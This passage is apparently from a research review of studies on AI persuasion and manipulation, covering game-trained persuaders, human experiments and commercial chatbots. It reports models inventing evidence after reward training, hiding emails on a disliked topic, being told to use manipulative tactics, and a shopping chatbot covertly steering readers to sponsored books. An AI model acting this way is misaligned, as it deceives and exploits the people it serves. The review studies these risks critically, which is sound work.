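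E[μ] = μ₀,

where the average runs over all the messages she might receive.

The sender can still benefit. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further information, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor then orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that half of them are innocent. The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge's beliefs still average out to the correct figure (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%).

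Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to argue for claims drawn from four collections of debates and arguments. The listener was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rated its support for each claim from 1 to 7. The researchers rewarded the persuader for raising that rating, then tested it on two other listeners that were not used in training. The table shows the average rise in support over three rounds of conversation.

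| Simulated listener | Small model before training | Small model after training (better of two methods) | DeepSeek-R1, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training helped with all three listeners, so at least some of what the model learned carried over to listeners it hadn't practised on. But the effects were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, training added 0.17 points on a scale of 1 to 7, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with none of this training, did more than a point better than the small model. The listener also mattered more than the training, since even the untrained model moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points.

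The task stayed the same, so these gains show transfer between listeners, not between tasks. The study included 45 people, but they only judged whether the simulated listener had reacted reasonably in 149 conversations, and nobody tried to persuade them.

### Learning to steer a vote

Social deduction games are closer to the manipulation games of 2020 because they have simple rules and a clear winner but also involve conversation and hidden motives. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In Avalon, players with hidden loyalties vote on who should go on each mission.

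Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained several small models on these games. Rewarding a model only for winning did not work reliably. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. A single win or loss depends on many statements, votes and mistakes by other players, so it gives the model little information about which of its actions helped.

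A model can also get better at a social game while saying less, because winning doesn't always require persuasion. The role that improved most clearly under this reward was Avalon's Assassin, who can win at the end by guessing which opponent is Merlin. As the model's results improved, its messages became shorter. It tended to agree briefly with the other players during the missions and rely on the final guess to win.

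The researchers had more success when they rewarded influence directly. In a short version of Werewolf, each model played the Minion, who knows which player is the wolf and wants the others to vote for somebody else. The model chose an innocent player and got a reward when the others voted for that player. Between the first and last 20 steps of training, the success rate rose by 28.7% for the best of the five models and by only 2.1% for the worst.

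A similar experiment in the game Avalon had a better control. The other players voted on a proposed team before and after hearing the model's message, so the researchers could see which votes had changed. The model's success in getting its target outcome rose by 10.6% to 21.3% over training.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play all the honest players in a nine-player game of Werewolf and tested it against wolves played by nine different language models. The trained model won 72% to 96% of its games. Other players voted as it intended 58% to 73% of the time, but many of those players were copies of the same model. Some of this success may reflect copies coordinating with each other, which would be little use for persuading strangers.

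Raters who read transcripts without knowing which model had produced them gave the trained model an average of 2.70 out of 5 for influence and coordination, compared with 1.54 for the untrained model. The study describes the raters as human, but it also mentions an evaluator from the same model family as one of the opponents, so some ratings may have come from a language model. The raters were also judging messages aimed at others, so their scores don't show that the messages would have persuaded them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success against other language models doesn't establish success against people, and they didn't test whether skill at these games carried over to anything outside them.

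### Did training teach manipulation or bring it out?

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, including sales pitches, courtroom dramas and descriptions of confidence tricks, before anyone trains it on a simple task such as a game. Training on the task may therefore teach it nothing new about manipulation and only make it more likely to use what it learned from that text.

The way GRPO works fits this explanation. It compares the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely, so a tactic has to appear in some attempt before training can reinforce it. The prosecutors in the study by Wei and colleagues invented about one claim per game before training. Williams and colleagues used a different method that also relied on the model's own replies, and they saw harmful behaviour emerge within a few rounds even though their model had been through safety training.

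Changing a model's instructions can have a similar effect without any training. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in conversations with a simulated user and found that the manipulation tactics of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, depended heavily on its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The model must already have been able to use these tactics.

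But many rounds of training can produce behaviour that the model would almost never have shown at the start. If each round makes speeches slightly more dishonest, those from the hundredth round may be very different from those from the first. The small gains that Cheng and You found with unfamiliar listeners could also be a real improvement in skill. The evidence can't rule this out, but for the model's disposition to manipulate, the simpler explanation is that training brings out existing behaviour, and this probably accounts for much of the effect.

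This would still count as transfer, because the training caused the change. The two-square adversary could at most have carried over its timing of rewards. But a language model rewarded for steering people in a button game might start using lies, flattery or threats elsewhere, even though none of them had any use in the game. If so, the simplicity of the training task would not limit the manipulation that followed.

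If a sentence of instructions can bring out the same tactics as training on games, a company that wants a manipulative model doesn't need that training. The greater concern would be developers who train models for sales or engagement and make them manipulative without intending to.

### How different were the tests?

Like the trials, the house and nutrition settings each have one persuader, one listener, a list of facts and a belief to change. A model that has learned to add useful facts to a list in court has an obvious opportunity to do the same when selling a house. Wei and colleagues built all 28 versions of the nutrition task from the same five statements, which they acknowledge limits its variety.

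The new settings were also no more complex than the old one. Describing a house with five features is probably easier than prosecuting a crime with a file of witness statements. The experiment shows a habit spreading between similar tasks, not from a simple task to a complicated one. Evidence for that would have to be something like a model that trains on Werewolf and then lies while handling a customer's complaint over several days.

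Misalignment seems to have spread more widely in *Shallow Beliefs*, but the paper's tests were not specifically about influencing people. Williams and colleagues often found no change on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which were less like their training conversations. The evidence for manipulation gets weaker as the tests differ more from the training.

### Can a model judge count lies?

Language models did most of the counting in these studies. In the courtroom experiment, the same Qwen model played the juror and judged the prosecutor's tactics. It was unreliable when Wei and colleagues simply asked it to find fabricated evidence, so they gave it a stricter procedure. It had to compare the speech with the numbered evidence and count only specific inventions, such as a named person, an object or a date. It was told not to count exaggerations, bad reasoning or doubtful cases. These rules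 make it unlikely that the judge greatly overcounted false claims.

The judge's mistakes also can't explain a sixfold increase by themselves if it makes them at the same rate before and after training. Bias could still matter if training changed the style of the speeches, for example by adding specific claims that the judge might mistake for made-up ones.

People checked the judge's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but they saw the judge's answers first, which may have influenced their own. The games also came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, so the check did not cover the models that invented the most evidence.

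The count of forbidden tactics is more open to question than the count of false claims, because it depends on what the researchers chose to forbid. The forbidden list includes telling the juror which decision to reach, which prosecutors routinely do. The list of legitimate tactics includes creating time pressure, appealing to guilt or fear, and presenting information that confirms what the listener already believes, any of which could exploit a weakness in how people decide. A count based on the definition of manipulation used here would remove some tactics and add others, so it could be higher or lower.

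### Would people believe it?

None of these experiments had a model try to persuade a person. No published study appears to have trained a model on a game such as Werewolf, a negotiation or Bayesian persuasion and then measured its influence on people in a different setting, although the field is growing so quickly that such a study would be easy to miss.

The training may look more effective with simulated listeners than it would be with people. A human juror would probably notice surveillance video in a trial from before 1913 and trust the prosecutor less afterward. As a judge, the Qwen model could check each claim against the list of evidence, and it accepted far fewer claims than it did as a juror. People who can look up a price or ask a friend fall somewhere between the juror and the judge.

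But a model can deceive more people without becoming more skilled, simply by making more false claims. Suppose each false claim has a 5% chance of misleading a customer, independently of the others. A model that makes one false claim per conversation misleads 5% of customers, and a model that makes six misleads about 26%. In practice, though, a customer is more likely to catch a false claim when there are six than when there is one, and may then stop believing the rest. With the simulated juror, more lies were associated with more convictions, but that juror was instructed to believe any evidence it heard.

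## Does success in a simple test predict success in realistic persuasion?

A test has predictive validity if its scores rise and fall with the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, pupils who do well in spelling tests may also tend to write better essays. A teacher could then use a spelling test to guess who will struggle with essays, even if extra spelling practice improves nobody's writing. Similarly, training a language model on a simple test might not make it more persuasive anywhere else, but a high score could still be a sign that the model is already persuasive.

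If a simple test predicted success in realistic persuasion, developers could run it on every new model and save experiments on people for the models that scored high. Two programs can play a game thousands of times overnight, while an experiment on people requires recruits, payments and ethical approval. To find out whether the simple test is predictive, researchers have to test the same persuaders both ways.

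### A game that punishes saying too much

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with human persuaders and with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. (The study of simulated listeners by Moore, Goodman and colleagues is a separate paper.) Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want. The researchers wanted to know whether a persuader can use that understanding to plan what to say.

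In their game, the persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, say A. Each proposal may raise or lower three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target knows five. The target starts out preferring C, and would prefer B if it learned the other four. It chooses A only if it learns two of those four and not the other two.

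Suppose a target wants faster development, safer models and more public trust. If the persuader says that option A speeds up development and option C makes models less safe, the target chooses A. If the persuader then adds that option B speeds up development and raises public trust, the target switches to B and the persuader loses.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned preferences, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information, and eloquence had no effect on it. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" version of the game, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

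A persuader who states n facts at random, perhaps repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both helpful ones. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6. Moore and colleagues used a rounder 10% as the chance level in the first experiment and 7.5% afterwards.

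### The same persuaders with human targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the program. They received assigned preferences and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. In the third, people acted on their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | o3 | Human persuaders |
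|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to discover what the target knew and wanted. It stated too many facts in these games, averaging 5.3 per game, while the human persuaders averaged 2.5 and asked more questions. It did the same with human targets but still succeeded.

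Across both versions of the third experiment, o3 won 66% of its games and the human persuaders won 45%. Most of this gap comes from the revealed version. In the hidden version, which o3 had failed against the program, its six-point lead could easily be due to chance. o3 also played only 41 of the games that counted, and its 94% win rate in the revealed version is 17 wins out of 18.

The researchers also dropped 224 of the 422 games in the third experiment because the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers. The results therefore describe people whose choices matched their stated preferences. However, o3 still led in the revealed version when the researchers relaxed this rule.

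One reason people were much easier to persuade than the program is that they often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. Another is that when two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. Moore and colleagues also worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 persuaded people 51% of the time, but the same conversations would have persuaded the program 2% of the time.

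When these people were assigned preferences, they never did worse than the program would have done, and in 19% of games they did better because some proposals suited both sides. Some of the persuaders' success therefore benefited the targets, so a high score in this game is not by itself a sign of manipulation. When people acted on their own preferences, persuaders could also try to change what the targets cared about. For example, o3 argued in one conversation that tight safety controls often hide problems.

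### What a failed test would have missed

If a developer had used the hidden game against the program as a safety test, they would have concluded that o3 was a much weaker persuader than an ordinary person. But o3 was at least as good as an ordinary person at persuading human targets. The test would have been misleading because the program lacked qualities that make people persuadable, such as a willingness to help the conversation along.

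The revealed game was a better predictor, since o3 outperformed the human persuaders both in that game and in the two experiments with people. But there were only two kinds of persuader to rank, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

The hidden game might still predict success in a narrower setting, where the target thinks carefully about each message, as a buyer for a large company might. Moore and colleagues suspect that human persuaders would have the advantage over models like o3 there, but they haven't tested this. To test the game's predictive validity directly, they suggest checking whether the individuals who do best against the program also do best with real people.

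### Six tasks with six definitions of success

Other researchers have looked for a general tendency to manipulate, which would allow one test to replace many. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models on several tasks, and the rankings barely agreed from task to task. They ran 13,590 scenarios, with five levels of instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and three levels each of incentive to manipulate and difficulty. Difficulty meant how hard the situation made it to succeed honestly or to manipulate. The table shows what they counted in each task and which of the three factors made the most difference.

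| Task | What the researchers counted | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over 100 tokens | Overstating one's own valuation by more than 10% | Incentive (the penalty for misstatement) |
| Debating a factual claim | Moving three simulated jurors at least 10 points towards the false side | Difficulty (what the jurors believed beforehand) |
| Sharing a village fund | Tokens kept back from the common pool | Instructions |
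| Selling a product | Misleading or false answers to a buyer's questions | Difficulty (how bad the product was) |
| Rating candidates on a committee | Private ratings that favoured an affiliated candidate | Difficulty (how weak that candidate was) |
| Sorting a user's inbox | Hiding important messages on a topic the company disliked | Instructions |

Zaman and colleagues conclude from the rankings in the first five tasks that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Four of the ten correlations between pairs of tasks were negative, and the highest was 0.55. With only six models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

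The tasks also measured very different things. The debate score records whether the jurors changed their minds, while the other scores record what the model did, whether or not it influenced anyone. A biased private rating can't influence the committee until the model shares it, and a model that keeps tokens back is being selfish but isn't necessarily persuading anyone. Even a single score can be hard to interpret. In a sample bargaining conversation, one agent said its valuation was modest, the other proposed that both state 80, and the first agreed. The scoring rule counted this as a lie because the first agent's true valuation was 1, even though it had told its partner the value was below 10. Low agreement between such scores is weak evidence about whether models have a general tendency to manipulate.

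The rankings also used only the scenarios in which the instructions permitted manipulation. They show which models manipulate most when allowed to, but a developer might care more about which ones manipulate without permission.

Zaman and colleagues were more successful at predicting what would influence the models in a new task. After five tasks, they proposed that difficulty matters most when a model has to distort facts, while instructions or incentives matter most when it misrepresents its future actions or acts against someone's interests. They then added the inbox task and recorded in advance their prediction that instructions would matter most in it. Instructions had about six times the effect of difficulty. One more task is a modest test, though, and the overall pattern could still be due to chance (p = 0.106 in an analysis that allowed for the small number of tasks).

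Llama 3.3 70B did behave similarly in both tasks. It was the only model that clearly kept hiding messages when its instructions forbade it, misdirecting important messages on the unwelcome topic about 20 percentage points more often than other important messages. In the village task, it withheld 42% of its tokens under similar instructions. Results from testing whether a model obeys a ban on manipulation may therefore carry over better than results from testing how much it manipulates when allowed to, but this pattern appeared in one model and nobody predicted it beforehand.

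### Ten thousand people and one model

None of those six tasks had human targets. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read information cards, and the rest discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges.

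In one version of these conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics to reach its goal. The cards also argued for one side, so comparing them with the conversations measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written information.

Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition or asking for an appointment with an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement, or stake extra money on their investment. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were all invented. The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" refers to people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

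| Topic and outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A developer who had tested only the investment task would expect the model to be far more persuasive than a set of cards, but in the health task, the version with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at changing people's minds. Participants there found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution about health may have made it dull. Unlike the others, the health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards on finance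 or policy.

Changes of mind also predicted poorly what people would do with their money. In finance, the model changed many more people's choice of fund than the cards did, but its advantage in getting them to stake money was only about a third as large. On policy, its small advantage in donations could be due to chance, although about 40% of people signed the petition after talking to it, against 34% after the cards. Participants in India were more likely than the others to commit to an action on policy and health, even though the treatment strengthened fewer of their existing beliefs. A test that measures only beliefs, in one country, could therefore miss a model's effect on behaviour in another.

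### Counting attempts and measuring effects

Many simple tests count how often a model attempts manipulation, because researchers can do this without human subjects. Such a count can predict harm only if more frequent attempts go along with more effective manipulation.

Success in a simple test did not predict success in persuading people about public policy. The version told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to judge which responses contained these cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases, so the difference between the two versions is more certain than either percentage.

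Manipulative tactics may still work. On health, the model changed significantly more minds when told to manipulate than when given the hidden-goal instructions (55% against 41%), and on finance it strengthened more people's existing preferences. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge, so we can't tell whether more frequent manipulation caused these differences. The two sets of instructions also differed in that only the hidden-goal version prohibited deception.

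Some tactics were linked to success and others to failure. In policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it blamed some other group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations. If the model turned to fear when someone was already resisting, fear would be correlated with failure even if it didn't cause it. Whatever the cause, a total that counts all tactics equally would hide these differences.

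The team also ran the policy conversations with simulated participants. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those with human participants, but the instructions to manipulate produced the higher rate in both cases. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for finding out which instructions make a model more manipulative, but not for estimating how often real people would encounter manipulation.

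In *CogManip*, a test by Yue and colleagues, attempts at manipulation seem at first to predict their effects very well. Each of 13 models talked with a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, and a judge rated 15 tactics from 0 to 10 in every conversation. The total manipulation score correlated at −0.89 with the user's resistance, so users tended to give in more where models manipulated more.

However, versions of GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, and the judge also read the tested model's private reasoning. The judge may describe a user as less independent because it found many tactics in the conversation. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each kind of scenario, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual conversations. The correlation shows that two scores agree within a simulation. DeepMind's policy experiment is a better guide to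 what such a score would predict outside a simulation, because it tested real people, who responded about equally to very different amounts of manipulation.

### What would validate a simple test?

None of these studies has yet shown that a simple test predicts how well different models persuade people. DeepMind's experiment included only one model, and the tests of many models had no human targets. The most promising tests are games in which the persuader already knows what the target wants, and simulated conversations on the same topic as the realistic setting. The least promising are counts of manipulative tactics and games against a target that behaves very unlike a person.

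To validate a candidate test, researchers would have to test many models both on it and on persuading people. Here is an invented example with six models.

| Model | Games won | Extra people persuaded, compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 9 points |
| B | 70% | 12 points |
| C | 55% | 5 points |
| D | 50% | 7 points |
| E | 30% | 1 point |
| F | 20% | 2 points |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

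ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Every model here is one place out, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 3% of the time. The game looks useful, since it separates the strong persuaders from the weak ones.

The correlation falls to 0.14 if we add a seventh model, G, which wins only 5% of its games but raises the share of people persuaded by 15 percentage points. G resembles o3, which failed against the program but did well with human targets. A developer who ran human experiments only on models that won at least half their games would never test G, the most persuasive of the seven. A validation study therefore needs different kinds of models from several developers, and it should report both the correlation and how many strong persuaders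 the test misses.

Such a study would also need a very large sample. If about half the participants are persuaded and each model talks to 1,000 of them, the difference between two models has a margin of error of more than four percentage points. That is larger than the gap between A and B, so their true order could be the reverse. With small samples, noise in the human results could make a good test look useless.

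Finally, the test would have to predict persuasion better than a model's general ability does. Yue and colleagues found that models with high scores on a public leaderboard also tended to have high manipulation scores, though GPT-5.4 was a notable exception. If newer and larger models are better at both playing games and persuading people, the two skills will be correlated even if the game measures nothing specific to persuasion. Developers could then get the same warning from the leaderboard without running the game.

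## How much do AI persuaders change what people do, in studies and outside them?

To validate a simple test, developers need reliable measurements of how much AI systems influence real people, and several large experiments now provide them. But nearly all took place online with paid participants, and most measured opinions, which participants could change without giving anything up.

### A chatbot against champion debaters

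Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Software randomly paired each participant with an AI system arguing for the proposal, a person arguing for it, or, as a control, a chatbot chatting about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

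The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
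|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It improved their effect by only about one point, which could be due to chance. Even the best of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

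People can agree with a policy on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more.

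This is good evidence that AI persuasion can change behaviour, but Wang and Navarro-Martinez found that people part more easily with money an experimenter has just given them. The canvassers also had to type, though most of their experience was presumably in speaking. In Google DeepMind's policy experiment, the model outperformed written cards by a much smaller margin on donations than on changing opinions.

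### Thirty-seven claims in one conversation

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

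Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A correlation between 13 averages can't show that the claims changed people's minds, because a persuader who writes more can also include more of anything else that might persuade. Randomly assigning persuaders' instructions gives better evidence of what caused the effect.

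*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study also led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

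Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from letting people interact with the model, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of participants, so they could detect differences that a smaller study would miss.

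The models were not more accurate when they gave more information. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under a different instruction. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Lies were no handicap either, since in the 2026 experiments the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought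 the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### Why facts are different from rewards

The two-square adversary influenced people only through payoffs. A chatbot arguing about tax gives people no reward for agreeing, but it can change an opinion in a single conversation using claims that the listener could in principle check. The adversary had no use for facts, and its skill at timing rewards would not help a chatbot choose which claims to make. Most of the measured effect of AI persuaders is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot could exploit the way people learn from rewards.

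Persuasion by facts can still be manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument the listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Under the third explanation, a listener who stops checking after the tenth claim and assumes the rest are sound is no longer weighing reasons. Someone who floods a conversation with claims to get this response is exploiting a weakness, even if every claim is true. The experiments can't separate the three explanations, so they can't show how much of the effect was rational persuasion.

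Facts may also work better on opinions than on actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which information-dense conversations did less to move people to political action. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to give concrete facts about what a single donation achieves.

### Training on persuasion itself

The 2026 study gave commercial models special instructions but did not train them further. The 2025 study also tested models optimised for persuasion.

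Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. The model, a version of GPT-4o, predicts from the conversation so far how persuasive a given reply will be. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

This method added 2.3 points on average with open-source Llama models. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so alike that using the reward model to choose between them made little difference. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive.

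This is roughly the procedure from the 2020 games, with the reward model in place of the learner model. The gains are some of the best evidence so far that the method can work in realistic conversation as well as in a game. But here it needed a great deal of data from the setting where the researchers wanted to persuade, and it used no adversary from a game.

A shortage of conversations labelled with their effects may be what limits the training of AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 study because the UK AI Security Institute's policy does not allow them to share the rest. One of their reasons for withholding this data is that others could train persuaders on it.

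The optimised Llama models also made accurate claims slightly less often, by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained to predict changes of opinion and did not separately reward accuracy. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained had a similar incentive and became far more dishonest, though their listener was more credulous.

### Votes, and what remains later

Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had chatbots campaign for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to an AFP report in Vanguard, the chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with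 one in 25 in the United States. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, which supports the idea that information drives the effect.

Rand, who also worked on this study, warned that stating an intention to vote is not the same as voting. How much that intention helps a campaign also depends on how long it lasts. The table shows what later surveys found.

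| Study and outcome | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 1 month | About a third of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), opinions after talking to AI | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| The same study, opinions after talking to people | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, which could be due to chance |
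| The same study, donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

These results make it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep pretending for months. But most of the effect had faded within a month in the first two studies, and about six sevenths had faded by the later follow-up.

How much the decay matters depends on the persuader's goal. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades the next day, and a campaign could hold its conversations just before an election. Someone who wants to change a habit or a lasting political loyalty would have to talk to people repeatedly, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of those conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

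### A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor

Stronger evidence of manipulation comes from a Princeton experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. Software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books they saw. Some participants used a search page or a chatbot that only put the sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot instructed to talk them into choosing a sponsored book.

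Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
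| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would lead people to pick sponsored products about 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but the share of sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The warning and labels reduced that share by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Results were similar across all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

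The software picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm for them was no evidence of their quality. Without the labels, the chatbot seemed to be giving impartial advice when it was not. This is deception, and therefore manipulation under the definition used here, even if every sentence about the books was true.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. The tactic that best predicted success was adding warnings and caveats about the unsponsored books. The next best predictor was describing those books briefly and flatly. When told to persuade openly, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so readers who were already easy to persuade might have led the chatbot to use more of them.

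The chatbot's method somewhat resembles that of the two-square adversary, which also worked partly by keeping people from learning what the other option offered. But the chatbot used dull descriptions rather than payoffs, and the people it influenced would choose only once.

### Did the readers feel cheated?

According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), another sign of manipulation is that people who look back on the decision feel "played" and can't make sense of their own motives. Salvi and colleagues ran an approximate test of this by letting participants swap their book for $1, then revealing the sponsorship and offering the swap again.

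Before the reveal, 30% to 39% of each group kept their book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, this share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. That is a net loss of about one in seven of those who had kept their book, so most still wanted it.

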